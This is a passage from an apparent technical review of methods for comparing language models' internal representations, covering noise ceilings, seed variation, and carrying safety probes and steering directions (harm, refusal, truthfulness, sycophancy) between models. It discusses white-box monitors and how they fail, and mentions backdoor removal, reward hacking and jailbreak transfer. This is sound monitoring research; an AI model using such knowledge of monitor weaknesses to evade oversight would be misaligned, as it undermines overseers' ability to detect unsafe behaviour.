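where r_A and r_B are the reliabilities. The true correlation can't exceed 1, so the ceiling is √(r_A r_B). Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of the true one, a step known as the correction for attenuation. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the ceiling is √0.42, or 0.65, and an observed 0.55 implies a true correlation of about 0.85.

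| Reliability of A | Reliability of B | Ceiling | True correlation implied by 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.23 |

The formula is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for Spearman.

The reliabilities must describe the same amount of data as the matrices being compared. If the prompts are split in half, the correlation r between the two halves' matrices gives the reliability of a matrix based on half the prompts. That is the right value if the researcher compares A's matrix from one half with B's matrix from the other. If the matrices are based on all the prompts, the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), estimates their reliability.

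In Tan and Deng's data, the average matrices of two halves of the participants correlated at 0.578, which gives a reliability of 0.732 for the whole group. The best vision model correlated at 0.390 with the group's average matrix, which is much less noisy than any one person's. A vision model's matrix has no measurement noise, so the correction divides only by the square root of the group's reliability, giving 0.390/√0.732, or 0.456. The square of this value is the share of reliable variance the model explained, about 21%.

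A ceiling can also show that low agreement is real. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant context affected eight language models on each question of a benchmark. Its effects on individual questions were almost uncorrelated between models. Noise can't explain this, because each model's results were fairly repeatable. With reliabilities of at least 0.75, a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as 0.22 or more.

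A corrected value above 1, as in the last row of the table, means either that the reliabilities were underestimated by chance or that the errors in the two matrices are not independent. Small errors in low reliabilities can change the result a lot, because the formula divides by them. Tan and Deng also compared brain responses before different rating tasks, and their corrected ratio reached 1.22 in the time window where reliability was 0.084. Reporting the raw correlation and both reliabilities lets readers spot such cases.

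### Choosing what to repeat

A language model produces the same matrix each time it processes the same prompts, so repeating the run gives a reliability of 1 and a noise ceiling of 1, which is useless. The researcher has to vary something other than the run, and what the ceiling means depends on what they vary.

Neuroscientists also have to choose how to estimate a noise ceiling. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), no participant saw the same stimulus twice, so the ceiling could not be based on repeated trials. The study used agreement between participants instead, which counted differences between people as noise along with errors in the scans.

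| What varies | What a score at the ceiling means |
|---|---|
| Other prompts for the same concepts | A and B agree as well as this number of prompts allows. |
| Paraphrases of the same prompts | A and B differ no more than the effect of rewording would explain. |
| Training seeds | A and B differ no more than two training runs of one model. |
| Other models of similar ability | A and B are as alike as comparable models usually are. |

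Variation between prompts is sampling error, so the correction for attenuation applies to it. Different seeds and models have learned different things, so the agreement between them is useful for comparison but doesn't set an upper limit. For example, a base model and its instruct version can easily agree more than two typical models do.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, studied 14 small language models using pairs of true and false sentences, grouped by the kind of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a place's continent. For each kind, Vicidomini found the main direction separating the true sentences from the false ones in each model, then computed the cosines between these directions. To estimate the reliability of each model's table of cosines, Vicidomini rebuilt it several times from different random samples of sentences. After correction for reliability,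 all 91 pairs of models agreed positively, with an average agreement of 0.798. The models share much of the arrangement of these directions, and since the average is below 1 even after correction, sampling of sentences probably doesn't explain the remaining differences.

A noise ceiling based only on new sentences leaves out other sources of variation, such as punctuation. Removing the full stop from the end of each sentence rotated the overall truth direction by more than 60°, and the tables with and without full stops correlated at 0.775.

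### How much training seeds differ

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. They measured the distances between each copy's representations of 1,000 test images. In the final layer, two copies shared 44% of the variance in these distances, a correlation of about 0.67. The lowest values in two other architectures were 71% and 62%. Compared with 0.67, a correlation of 0.55 between two different networks would be quite high.

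Most of the disagreement was over how images were arranged within categories. When the team averaged the activations for each of the ten categories first, the shared variance rose from 44% to 88%. Averaging alone doesn't explain the rise, because averages over random groups of images agreed less. A seed ceiling for concept averages is therefore likely to be much higher than one for single prompts, so researchers shouldn't use one in place of the other.

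*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public set of repeated training runs for language models. It has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and each run uses a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the training data. Probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment, gave similar results across seeds. Answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Two of the 50 runs were outliers because their training became unstable, and a ceiling based on two or three seeds could depend heavily on whether it included such a run.

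These results concern probes and answers, not distances between prompts. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) compared representations more directly, training 25 small GPT-2 models, five on each of five kinds of text, and using 243 English sentences to measure CKA between models with the same training data. The averages below cover the last eight of the twelve layers.

| Training data | CKA between seeds |
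|---|---|
| English stories | 0.90 |
| Machine code | 0.86 |
| C | 0.81 |
| Python | 0.71 |
| Assembly | 0.69 |
| None (random weights) | 0.67 |

Models trained from different seeds can agree closely without representing the sentences well. The models trained on machine code agreed almost as closely as those trained on English, even though the machine-code data contained only 1% of the vocabulary in these sentences. The machine-code models' activations varied along only about three directions, which gave them few ways to disagree. The distances between sentences in these models matched the brain responses of people reading the sentences no better than the distances in untrained networks did.

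Other studies of seeds can't supply a ceiling for prompts because they measure something else. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports correlations above 0.99 between seeds, but these compare the pattern of similarity among each model's layers. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that the axes of nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters were related by what looked like random rotations, which don't affect straight-line or cosine distances. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that four seeds of a small model developed matching large-scale structure but differed in some details, as with the image classifiers.

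A low correlation is also hard to explain without a seed ceiling. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, trained tiny models with the same architecture on an artificial language. One learned to predict the next token and another to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Their distance matrices correlated at only about 0.08 in both hidden layers. The difference in training objective explains this low correlation only if two models with the same objective but different seeds correlate much more strongly.

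This kind of ceiling is hard to obtain for the chat models that matter to safety, because developers rarely release repeated runs of large models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that remained private. Repeating only the safety training would take less compute and be more directly relevant to refusal. But these runs would all start from one base model, so they would probably agree more closely with each other than separately trained models could.

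### When agreement exceeds the ceiling

A ceiling based on new prompts can be too low for a study that gives both models the same prompts, because the models share sampling errors. Suppose that half of the variance in each matrix reflects the concepts and half reflects the particular prompts, and that both models respond to these prompts identically. New prompts reproduce only the concept half, so each matrix has a reliability of 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.5. On the same prompts, however, the two matrices correlate at 1, and dividing by the ceiling gives a corrected correlation of 2, which is impossible. With different prompts for each model, the matrices would correlate at 0.5 and the corrected value would correctly be 1.

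Vicidomini found that giving Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same sentences raised their agreement slightly, by 0.035 with a standard error of 0.016, and therefore based the main results on different samples for each model. The increase could be much larger with only a few prompts per concept.

Errors that all the replicates share have the opposite effect, because they raise the ceiling. When Tan and Deng removed the difference between their two blocks of scenes, the ceiling's lower bound fell from 0.281 to 0.193. A correlation of 0.098 is 51% of the corrected bound but would have been only 35% of the uncorrected one. Paraphrases that all follow one template could inflate a ceiling for language models in the same way.

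### Splitting features is not repeating a measurement

*Geometric Stability* proposes a score that is easy to mistake for reliability. It randomly splits the numbers in each activation, not the prompts, into two halves and computes a matrix of cosine distances from each half. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two matrices, averaged over many splits.

The score measures whether part of an activation is enough to recover the geometry, not whether new prompts would give the same matrix. If eight deception prompts happen to mention money too often, both halves of the activation can reflect that error, and the score can be high even though a new sample of prompts would change the matrix.

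The score can also be low when the matrix is perfectly reliable. In one demonstration, rotating the activations so that each coordinate held a separate principal component cut the score from 0.903 to nearly zero but left the CKA with the original activations at 1. Because rotating the axes doesn't change how reliable the distances are, the score can't replace r_A or r_B in the correction for attenuation.

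### Setting floors

Parra's study also shows that a score can mislead without a floor. Besides comparing distances, it used each model's activations to predict the brain responses of people reading English. In one dataset, models trained on code reached an average correlation of 0.266 between predicted and measured responses. Untrained networks, which set the floor, reached 0.274, so the code models' score is not evidence that learning to program makes a model more brain-like. Models trained on English stories reached 0.325, so only they appeared to gain anything from training. With just three untrained networks for comparison, though, that gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

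Different floors isolate different explanations for agreement about a safety concept.

| Floor | What agreement above it suggests |
|---|---|
| Two untrained networks | The models share something they learned. |
| The same two models on unrelated concepts | The agreement is unusually high for this safety concept. |
| A chat model and the other model's base version | The later training of the second model made the two more alike. |

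The most direct way to test whether a result is specific to safety is to repeat the comparison on unrelated concepts. If two models correlate at 0.8 on 11 types of refusal and also at 0.8 on 11 types of household advice, the models are similar in general, not specifically on refusal. The two sets need equal numbers of concepts and prompts, and the researcher should correct both correlations for reliability. Otherwise refusal could score higher only because its prompts are more uniform.

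Base models can show whether a shared arrangement predates chat training. In Vicidomini's study, the base version of Qwen 2.5 3B had an average corrected agreement of 0.855 with the other 13 models, and the instruct version had 0.857. Instruction training therefore barely changed this model's agreement with the others on truth. For Gemma 2 2B, agreement was lower in the instruct version (0.670) than in the base version (0.779).

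Vicidomini also checked the models' input layer, where all 528 cosines between the truth directions were identical, as expected when every activation comes from the same final full stop. The arrangement must therefore arise in later layers. This is a useful check on a dataset, because any structure at the input layer would come from the tokens alone.

Untrained networks provide a different floor from chance. Gröger and colleagues estimate chance by shuffling the prompts, which removes any relation between the two representations, whereas two untrained networks still respond to the same tokens in similar ways. Trained models can score below the untrained floor. In Parra's study, models trained on stories and models trained on code had a CKA of about 0.51 with one another in the later layers, compared with 0.67 for untrained networks, so training on different data had apparently made the networks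 less alike.

Some researchers report where a score lies between its floor and its ceiling:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With Parra's floor of 0.67 and a ceiling of 0.90, a CKA of 0.80 is 57% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. But that floor comes from a single pair of untrained networks, and if it were 0.72, the same score would be 44% of the way up. Reporting the score, floor and ceiling is safer than reporting the percentage alone.

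When a control does as well as the real model, *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) sensibly keeps the result but labels it as explained by the control. Under the same rule, a study of refusal would report a correlation of 0.8 between two chat models but not attribute it to safety training if one of them correlated just as well with the other's base model.

### What reaching the ceiling shows

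If the correlation between two models reaches the ceiling, we can't reject the hypothesis that their geometries match. This is strong evidence of a match when the ceiling is high and precise, but weak when it is low. For example, if both models have a reliability of 0.2, the ceiling is a correlation of 0.2. With 11 concepts and 55 distances, that correlation has a p-value of about 0.07 even if the distances are treated as independent, so it is also compatible with no relation. When the ceiling is low, Nili and colleagues advise improving the experiment, which for language models usually means using more prompts per concept.

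A score below the ceiling is more informative if the gap is larger than the uncertainty in both the score and the ceiling. Schütt and colleagues' software marks models that fall significantly below the ceiling's lower bound. An unmarked model may be a good match, or there may be too little data to detect a gap.

Wrong models can also reach the ceiling. In one of Nili and colleagues' simulations, two models that predicted only categories reached the ceiling and scored significantly higher than the true model, because Spearman correlation favors predictions with ties. With Kendall's tau-a, the true model scored highest.

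A ceiling also doesn't correct for anything that the similarity score misses. The earlier pair of models, which differed only in the deleted harm direction, had a correlation of 0.9997, so it would reach almost any realistic ceiling.

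## Carrying probes and steering directions from one model to another

The direct way to test whether a probe or steering direction from model A works in model B is to map it into B and try it. This doesn't depend on any similarity score, and it would detect the missing harm direction that a correlation of 0.9997 did not reveal.

### One rule for steering directions, another for probes

Even models that differ only in their training seed, such as the nine small Pythia models described earlier, need a map between them, because a direction copied unchanged from one to another would be meaningless.

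To fit a map, a researcher runs both models on the same texts, which are unrelated to the concept. Let h_A and h_B be the two models' activations for one text. The researcher then finds the matrix M and offset b that bring M h_A + b as close as possible to h_B over all the texts. A second matrix N and offset c predict h_A from h_B. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fits both maps on 12,800 texts by ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

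Adding a steering direction δ to A's activation h_A changes the predicted activation in B from M h_A + b to M h_A + Mδ + b. The matching steering direction in B is therefore Mδ.

A probe is a list of weights w that gives an activation the score w·h_A. In B the researcher has only h_B, so the prediction N h_B + c takes the place of h_A:

w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c.

Nᵀ is the transpose of N (N with its rows and columns swapped), and Nᵀw contains the probe's new weights. The constant w·c shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the AUROC.

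Suppose B's activations equal A's except that the second number is ten times as large. The steering direction (1, 1) then becomes (1, 10) in B, while the probe (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.1). Using the steering rule for the probe would give (1, 10), which gives A's second number 100 times the weight of its first.

The same mistake lowers probe performance in real models. With the right rule, probes carried into Gemma 3 12B kept 86–91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes. With the steering rule, they kept between −10% and 17%, where a negative value means worse than guessing. Probes carried into Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 3.5 9B were less affected and kept 62–87% with the steering rule.

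The two rules are the same when the map is a rotation, because a rotation's transpose is its inverse. Some researchers therefore fit only a rotation, as in the Procrustes distance.

### Controls and equal side effects

A carried direction needs more than one comparison.

| Compare the carried direction with | Reason |
|---|---|
| B's own probe or direction | It shows how well the concept can be detected or steered in B at all. |
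| A random direction | Any push of this size might change the output. |
| The same direction carried by a map fitted on mismatched texts | The map might send every direction towards something that affects B. |
| A direction computed from shuffled labels | Any difference between averages of these texts might have the effect. |

Steering with random directions can also change a model's answers. When the same study steered its three models towards answering "I don't know", the share of such answers rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the models were wrong and unsure. Random directions raised it by 1 to 9 points.

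The comparison is fair only when the directions have equal side effects, because stronger steering increases both the intended effect and the side effects. The study measured side effects on 200 neutral sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. It applied each direction at several strengths and estimated the steering effect at a fixed divergence. This control is good but imperfect, because two directions that disturb neutral text equally may still disturb the prompts of interest unequally.

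### Probes keep more than steering directions do

Llama, Qwen and Gemma form six ordered pairs of source and target. The study used three concepts and, in each model, a layer fixed in advance at about 44% of the model's depth. "Unknown" refers to questions for which none of a model's six answers was correct.

| Concept | Above-chance AUROC kept by probes | Effect kept by steering directions |
|---|---|---|
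| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment | 86–91% | 65–93% |
| Unknown | 89–96% | 30–79% |

Nine of the 12 pairs for truthfulness and sentiment were inconclusive under the thresholds described earlier (at least 0.8 for strong sharing, below 0.5 for weak), mostly because steering kept between 50% and 80% of its effect. One pair shared the probe but not the steering direction, and two shared both.

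Part of the gap between probes and steering comes from measuring probes by AUROC. Because AUROC can't exceed 1, a good probe can lose much of its separation (the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations) before its AUROC falls far. For example, if a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 loses a third of its separation, its AUROC falls only to about 0.90, which is still 84% of the above-chance value. Measured by separation, the carried probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 65–79% of their original value, and they beat steering in nine of 12 pairs, compared with 11 when measured by AUROC. The advantage held in every pair for truthfulness and for "unknown".

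The maps may also cause some of the steering loss. They explained 48–70% of the variance in the target's activations on neutral text but only 13–47% on text about the concepts. The 12 pairs involve only three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects eight pairs.

A direction can be nearly useless as a probe and still steer another model. Gemma's mean-difference direction for truthfulness separates true from false answers with an AUROC of only 0.60, but when the steering rule carried it into Llama and Qwen, it steered them 62% and 69% as strongly as their own directions did.

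None of the three concepts is harm, deception or refusal. Truthfulness is the closest to deception, but a model can represent which answer is true without representing an intention to lie.

### Ten behaviours in five model families

In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) covered more behaviours, including refusal and toxicity, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Gemma 2 9B. They used 300 anchor prompts, much as *Rift* used 48, instead of fitting a map for each pair of models.

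1. For each behaviour, they computed a difference of means from 100 positive and 100 negative prompts in each source model.
2. They described each direction by its cosines with the model's 300 anchor activations, after subtracting the average anchor. A direction of any width thus becomes a list of 300 numbers.
3. They averaged these lists over the four source models.
4. To steer the fifth model, they multiplied each of its own anchor activations by the matching number in the averaged list and added up the results.

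The fifth model only has to process the anchors, without any labels. But the last step doesn't exactly reverse the second, because the sum exaggerates directions in which the anchors vary a lot. Even carrying a direction from a model to itself would therefore change the direction.

Directions for the same behaviour had an average cosine of 0.79 among the four families other than Gemma, and 0.19 between Gemma and those four. Kim and Han then trained probes on the anchor coordinates of the source models and tested them on the model left out. The table gives six of the ten behaviours, with cosines averaged over pairs of models.

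| Behaviour (positive / negative texts) | Cosine, four families | AUROC, four families | Cosine with Gemma | AUROC in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (harmful / harmless requests) | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Toxicity (toxic comments / news) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics (maths / other questions) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Factual (exam / opinion questions) | 0.83 | 1.00 | −0.12 | 0.83 |
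| Science (science / other questions) | 0.57 | 0.94 | −0.08 | 0.56 |
| Emotion (anger / joy) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.59 |

The refusal result is encouraging, but "refusal" is a misleading name because the probe detects harmful requests whether or not the model refuses them. The same probes were also tested on two other benchmarks. On JailbreakBench they reached 0.81 in the four families and 0.68 in Gemma, and on XSTest they reached 0.96 in the four families and 0.78 in Gemma.

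The toxicity result is weaker than its AUROC of 1.00 suggests. The toxic texts were online comments and the non-toxic texts were news articles, so a probe that recognised only the style of online comments could score just as well. For four behaviours, the positive and negative texts came from different datasets in this way, and the probes' AUROC averaged about 0.98 across the four families. For the other six, both kinds of text came from the same dataset, and the average was about 0.92.

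The anchors are a related problem, because 80 of the 300 came from safety benchmarks and 40 from datasets about toxic text. Any direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts will therefore have a similar pattern of cosines with these 120 anchors in every model, even if the directions differ in finer ways. Reducing the number of anchors to 75 hardly affected detection in Mistral, but the smaller set had the same mix of topics. Repeating the comparison without the safety and toxicity anchors would be more informative.

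Gemma's low cosines could partly reflect noise. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that repeated estimates of mean-difference directions in Gemma 2 2B, from 250 pairs of texts, agreed at only 0.76, compared with about 0.97 in seven other models. If Kim and Han's larger Gemma were equally unreliable, noise would limit its cosines with other families to about √(0.76 × 0.97), or 0.86. Their samples were smaller, so the true limit may be lower, but agreement between repeated estimates in Gemma would have to be close to 0.04 for noise alone to explain an average cosine of 0.19.

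### Steering Mistral with other models' directions

Kim and Han steered Mistral with directions averaged over the other four families, at strengths from −5 to +5. Refusal here means the share of outputs that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged safe.

| Test set | No steering | Carried direction at +5 | Mistral's own at +5 | Random at +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
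| JailbreakBench | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| XSTest | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The paper's main figures are the differences between steering at −5 and at +5, which are 0.22, 0.43 and 0.46 for the three test sets. Much of the change on WildJailbreak and XSTest came from negative steering, which made Mistral refuse less. On JailbreakBench, the direction carried over from another model raised the safe share by 0.32, but a random direction also raised it by 0.14. Incoherent answers are usually safe, so some of these gains may reflect damage to the model rather than refusals. All the directions had the same length, but their side effects could still have differed.

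The carried direction produced 71% as much change between −5 and +5 as Mistral's own direction on WildJailbreak, 98% as much on JailbreakBench and 84% as much on XSTest. For sentiment and emotion, the shares were 46% and 45%. The range is about the same as the 44–93% for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, although the maps, behaviours and measures were different. For the two kinds of social bias and for mathematics, even Mistral's own directions had no consistent effect, so the failure of the carried ones isn't evidence against transfer.

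### Choosing layers by the outcome

For each of five models, Kim and Han picked the layer, out of seven depths, that gave the highest cosine between families. The reported 0.79 is therefore partly the result of choosing from 16,807 possible combinations of layers, and the same layers would probably give a lower value for new behaviours. This selection may have raised the value only modestly, because the cosines were fairly stable across the middle layers.

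Their results also suggest that the most similar layers aren't the best for transfer. With the selected layers, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.90 across the five target models, and a classifier for ten behaviours was correct 70% of the time. Using the layer five-eighths of the way through each model instead gave 0.91 and 74%.

Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the depth in advance, as Alpman and Altun also did, or by using every layer. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) joined the activations from all of a model's layers into one long list and measured its angles to a set of anchors. Researchers who need to search for layers can choose them using one set of concepts and report the results for another.

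### Detecting harmful requests and predicting behaviour

Alpman and Altun focused on detection, partly because their early attempts to write rotated activations back into a model failed the criteria they had set. They fitted rotations on 600 neutral sentences and used them to transfer difference-of-means probes between all 30 ordered pairs of six models. A probe for unsafe requests, trained on one benchmark and tested on another (XSTest), had a typical AUROC of 0.97 after transfer, compared with 0.98 for the target model's own probe. For probes that distinguish true from false answers, the typical AUROC was 0.82 after transfer, compared with 0.87 for the target model's own.

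Vocabulary doesn't seem to explain the safety results. On JailbreakBench requests, two classifiers that used only the text each reached an AUROC of 0.76, while the carried probes reached 0.95.

Transfer was worse for sycophancy, where the probe had to predict whether the target model would change its answer to agree with the user. The AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for difference-of-means probes and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression probes. The models often changed their answers on different prompts. On one subset, where Cohen's κ was only 0.26, these differences accounted for nearly all of the drop in AUROC for difference-of-means probes.

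Refusal would pose the same problem, because even a probe carried over perfectly from A would predict A's refusals rather than B's. A probe for harm largely avoids this problem because its target is the same in both models.

Bakker and Louizos found good transfer using labels closer to a model's behaviour. Six models answered prompts from two safety datasets, and Llama Guard labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Probes carried to a new model reached AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.84 on the two datasets, compared with 0.95 and 0.88 for probes trained in that model on the same anchor coordinates. But the probes read activations from the answer, so they were recognising unsafe text the model had already written, which is easier than predicting whether an answer will be unsafe before it begins.

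Their average loss across all tasks was at most 15% of above-chance performance, though some tasks lost far more. On two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.73, a loss of about 40% by the same measure. The concept was still easy to read in the target models, so a failed transfer doesn't show that a model lacks it. The anchor-based method may have caused some of these losses. In Alpman and Altun's comparison on four tasks, rotated probes beat it by 0.11 to 0.19 in AUROC.

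A high AUROC also doesn't show which cut-off to use. When Alpman and Altun chose a cut-off that gave 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from a different dataset, the carried probe wrongly flagged 31% of safe XSTest prompts, and the target's own probe flagged 27%. With a cut-off based on other safe XSTest prompts, false alarms stayed near 5%, and the carried probe caught 81% of unsafe requests, compared with 86% for the target's own. An auditor therefore needs harmless prompts from the setting where the probe will run, even if no harmful ones are available.

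Carrying a probe from one model to another may save only a small amount of labelled data. A carried probe for unsafe requests did about as well as one trained on four labelled prompts in the target model. The carried probe for true and false answers matched one trained on about 21 labelled examples, and the one for a set of mathematics problems matched one trained on about 57.

### More evidence on steering

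Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, applied learned maps to two safety tasks, making a model refuse harmful requests and removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. They trained a separate map for every pair of models. Their results show that these interventions can transfer between models, but the studies that hold side effects equal better indicate how much is lost in the transfer.

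In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed the direction for each word that, at a given layer, most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, either at once or later in the text. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The rotated directions had 92% of the steering effect of directions carried by an unrestricted linear map.

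That percentage compares two maps, so it isn't comparable to the 44–93% reported for truthfulness and sentiment, which compares a carried direction with the target model's own. The comparison between maps does suggest that, for single words, a map limited to rotation can carry most of what an unrestricted linear map can. Refusal may be harder to carry because it involves a choice between whole responses rather than a preference for one word.

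Another route uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a single set of features for four language models. For 88 of 90 features, one label fitted all four models, and strengthening the same feature moved every model towards the same concept. But the features' roles in producing the output matched only partly, so a shared label doesn't guarantee that each model uses the feature in the same way.

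Jailbreak prompts written for one model often work on others, but shared training data or similar safety policies could explain this even if the models have no direction in common.

### Does similarity predict transfer?

The evidence from real models is weak and depends on what "similarity" means. One measure is the cosine between a direction carried over from another model and the target model's own direction. Alpman and Altun's carried probes for mathematics problems had a cosine of only about 0.13 with the target's own probes but kept about 95% of their above-chance AUROC.

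Two probes with a low cosine can still rank prompts alike. Suppose that B's own probe is (1, 0) and the carried probe is (1, 7.6), which gives a cosine of 0.13. If the second coordinate of B's activations is nearly the same for every prompt, the carried probe's second weight adds nearly the same amount to every score and barely changes the ranking.

Steering can also work when the cosine is low. Sentiment directions carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own direction, no higher than directions computed from shuffled labels would have. They still produced 72% and 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's own direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* attributes this to Gemma's own mean difference, most of which appears to lie along directions unrelated to sentiment. A low cosine may therefore reflect the target model's direction more than the carried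 one.

Kim and Han's results allow a rough test of whether probes transfer better for behaviours with higher cosine similarity across families. In Gemma, the Spearman correlation between a behaviour's average cosine with the other families and the AUROC of its carried probe is only 0.31 over the ten behaviours. In the other families, emotion had a high cosine (0.85) but the lowest AUROC (0.77), while science had the lowest cosine (0.57) and an AUROC of 0.94. Some of these differences may come from how easy each behaviour is to detect in any model, which could only be checked by comparison with the target models' own probes. Across families, Gemma was the one clear outlier, with both the lowest similarity and the worst detection.

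How well a map fits might also predict how well steering transfers. The maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma fitted the truthfulness texts best when Gemma was the target, but steering towards truthfulness worked worst there. Across the six source-target pairs, the Spearman correlation between fit and steering effect was −0.77 for truthfulness and about 0.4 for sentiment. Six pairs that share three models can't establish either relationship, but these results don't support the idea that a better fit means better steering.

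Alpman and Altun changed the fit directly by trying different kinds of map on the same models.

| Map fitted on 600 neutral sentences | Cosine between mapped and actual activations | AUROC of carried probes, four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Rotation after whitening | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Ridge regression and three nonlinear maps | 0.66–0.71 | 0.81–0.85 |

The rotation carried probes best despite fitting worst, even with 20,000 sentences. As in the earlier example of a harm direction with 1% of the variance, directions with little variance mattered. On neutral text, a quarter of the directions held 97% of the variance. Ridge regression could therefore fit well while shrinking the rest, whereas a rotation can't shrink any direction within the space it maps. Those other directions held 20% of the weight of the target's own truthfulness probe and 40% of the weight of its mathematics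 probe.

Rotations don't always work better. In the study of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, a rotation and a ridge map carried probes about equally well in 10 of 12 pairs, and the ridge map was clearly better in the other two. Neither result shows that more similar models transfer worse, because the models stayed the same and only the maps changed. The results do imply that researchers shouldn't choose a map by its fit on neutral text.

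Training can also change similarity and transfer separately. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) studies a simplified setting in which two languages share a hidden hierarchy of variables. The shared hierarchy alone was enough to give the languages similar geometries inside the model, but a probe trained on one language worked on the other only if the model's training data also mixed the two. The amount of data the model needed was inversely proportional to how often the languages were mixed. The probe was applied without a map between the languages' representations, so the result explains why similar geometry isn't enough to reuse a probe directly, but it doesn't explain why a mapped probe would fail.

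An activation mapped from one model to another can be accurate enough to identify a text without making the target model produce similar text. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained maps between four pairs of models. For three pairs, the mapped activation of a new question was closest to the correct one among 20 in 45–50% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing. The fourth map, into FLAN-T5, which has a different architecture, did no better than guessing. For the other three pairs, Cárdenas Piepereit then replaced the target model's activation with the mapped one and checked whether the generated text resembled the original question. It did in 23% of trials from Qwen2 0.5B to Phi-3-mini, and never in the control with the wrong question. It also never did in the two pairs with Mistral 7B as the target.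 Each pair had only 30 trials, based on ten questions, so the test could have missed a small effect.

In *Contrastive-Difference CKA Reveals Concept-Specific Structural Alignment Across Language Model Architectures*, Gao (2026) found the opposite mismatch, with probes transferring better than the geometry would suggest. Gao computed CKA on the differences between the activations of paired texts with and without a concept. Taking differences removes much of what the two texts in a pair have in common. Agreement between models was moderate, but probes transferred almost perfectly for all six kinds of concept. The difference in score between matching and non-matching concepts was statistically significant for five of them, but not for safety (p = 0.08).

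When nearly every probe transfers well, no score can predict much about how they differ. Gao therefore recommends using this version of CKA to spot unusual model families, such as Gemma, rather than to predict how accurate a transferred probe will be.

The best opposing evidence is still the earlier study of joined vision networks, which didn't test small safety concepts. When Usama and Chang carried a probe for correct answers between language models, it barely beat guessing despite high CKA.

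A fixed cut-off would not help, because scores vary too much between studies. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports CKA values of at most about 0.2 between families of small models, using a version of CKA that corrects for the upward bias from small samples. Murphy and Brostow used the same kind of correction and found an average of 0.76 for activations in late layers. They averaged each word's activation over many texts and used models of up to 32 billion parameters.

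A similarity score is most tempting when an auditor has no labelled texts and so can't measure a carried probe's AUROC in the new model. As a more direct substitute, Bakker and Louizos tested each source model's probe on the other source models, where labels existed, and carried over the one that did best. On four-choice questions from TruthfulQA, this raised the AUROC in the new models from 0.74 to 0.77. The gain on most other question sets was 0.01 or less, partly because probes for those already transferred almost perfectly.

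## A worked assessment: 1,036 concepts and a correlation of 0.987

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, October 2026) makes one of the strongest published claims about shared safety concepts. It compared how three language models arrange 1,036 concepts related to AI safety and found a typical correlation of 0.987. The paper concludes that the models' geometry matches closely enough for one of these models to serve as a proxy for the others, without cross-model validation, on broad questions about which concepts lie near each other.

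### Design and result

Each concept is paired with a named opposite, such as genuine goal pursuit with reward hacking. The 1,036 pairs fall into 148 classes. One class contains 19 pairs about truthfulness and deception, so the study doesn't treat all deception as a single condition.

The team described each pair in a sentence or two, and two language models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the stories. For each setup, the generator wrote one story for each side of the pair, with the same characters and situation. Across five languages, ten genres and ten setups, the two generators wrote 1,000 stories for each side of a pair, or 2,072,000 in total, for about $500.

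The team then ran the stories through Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and averaged each model's activations over every token after the first 50. For each pair, they subtracted one side's mean from the other's. This gave 1,036 concept directions per model, and 536,130 cosines between pairs of directions within each model.

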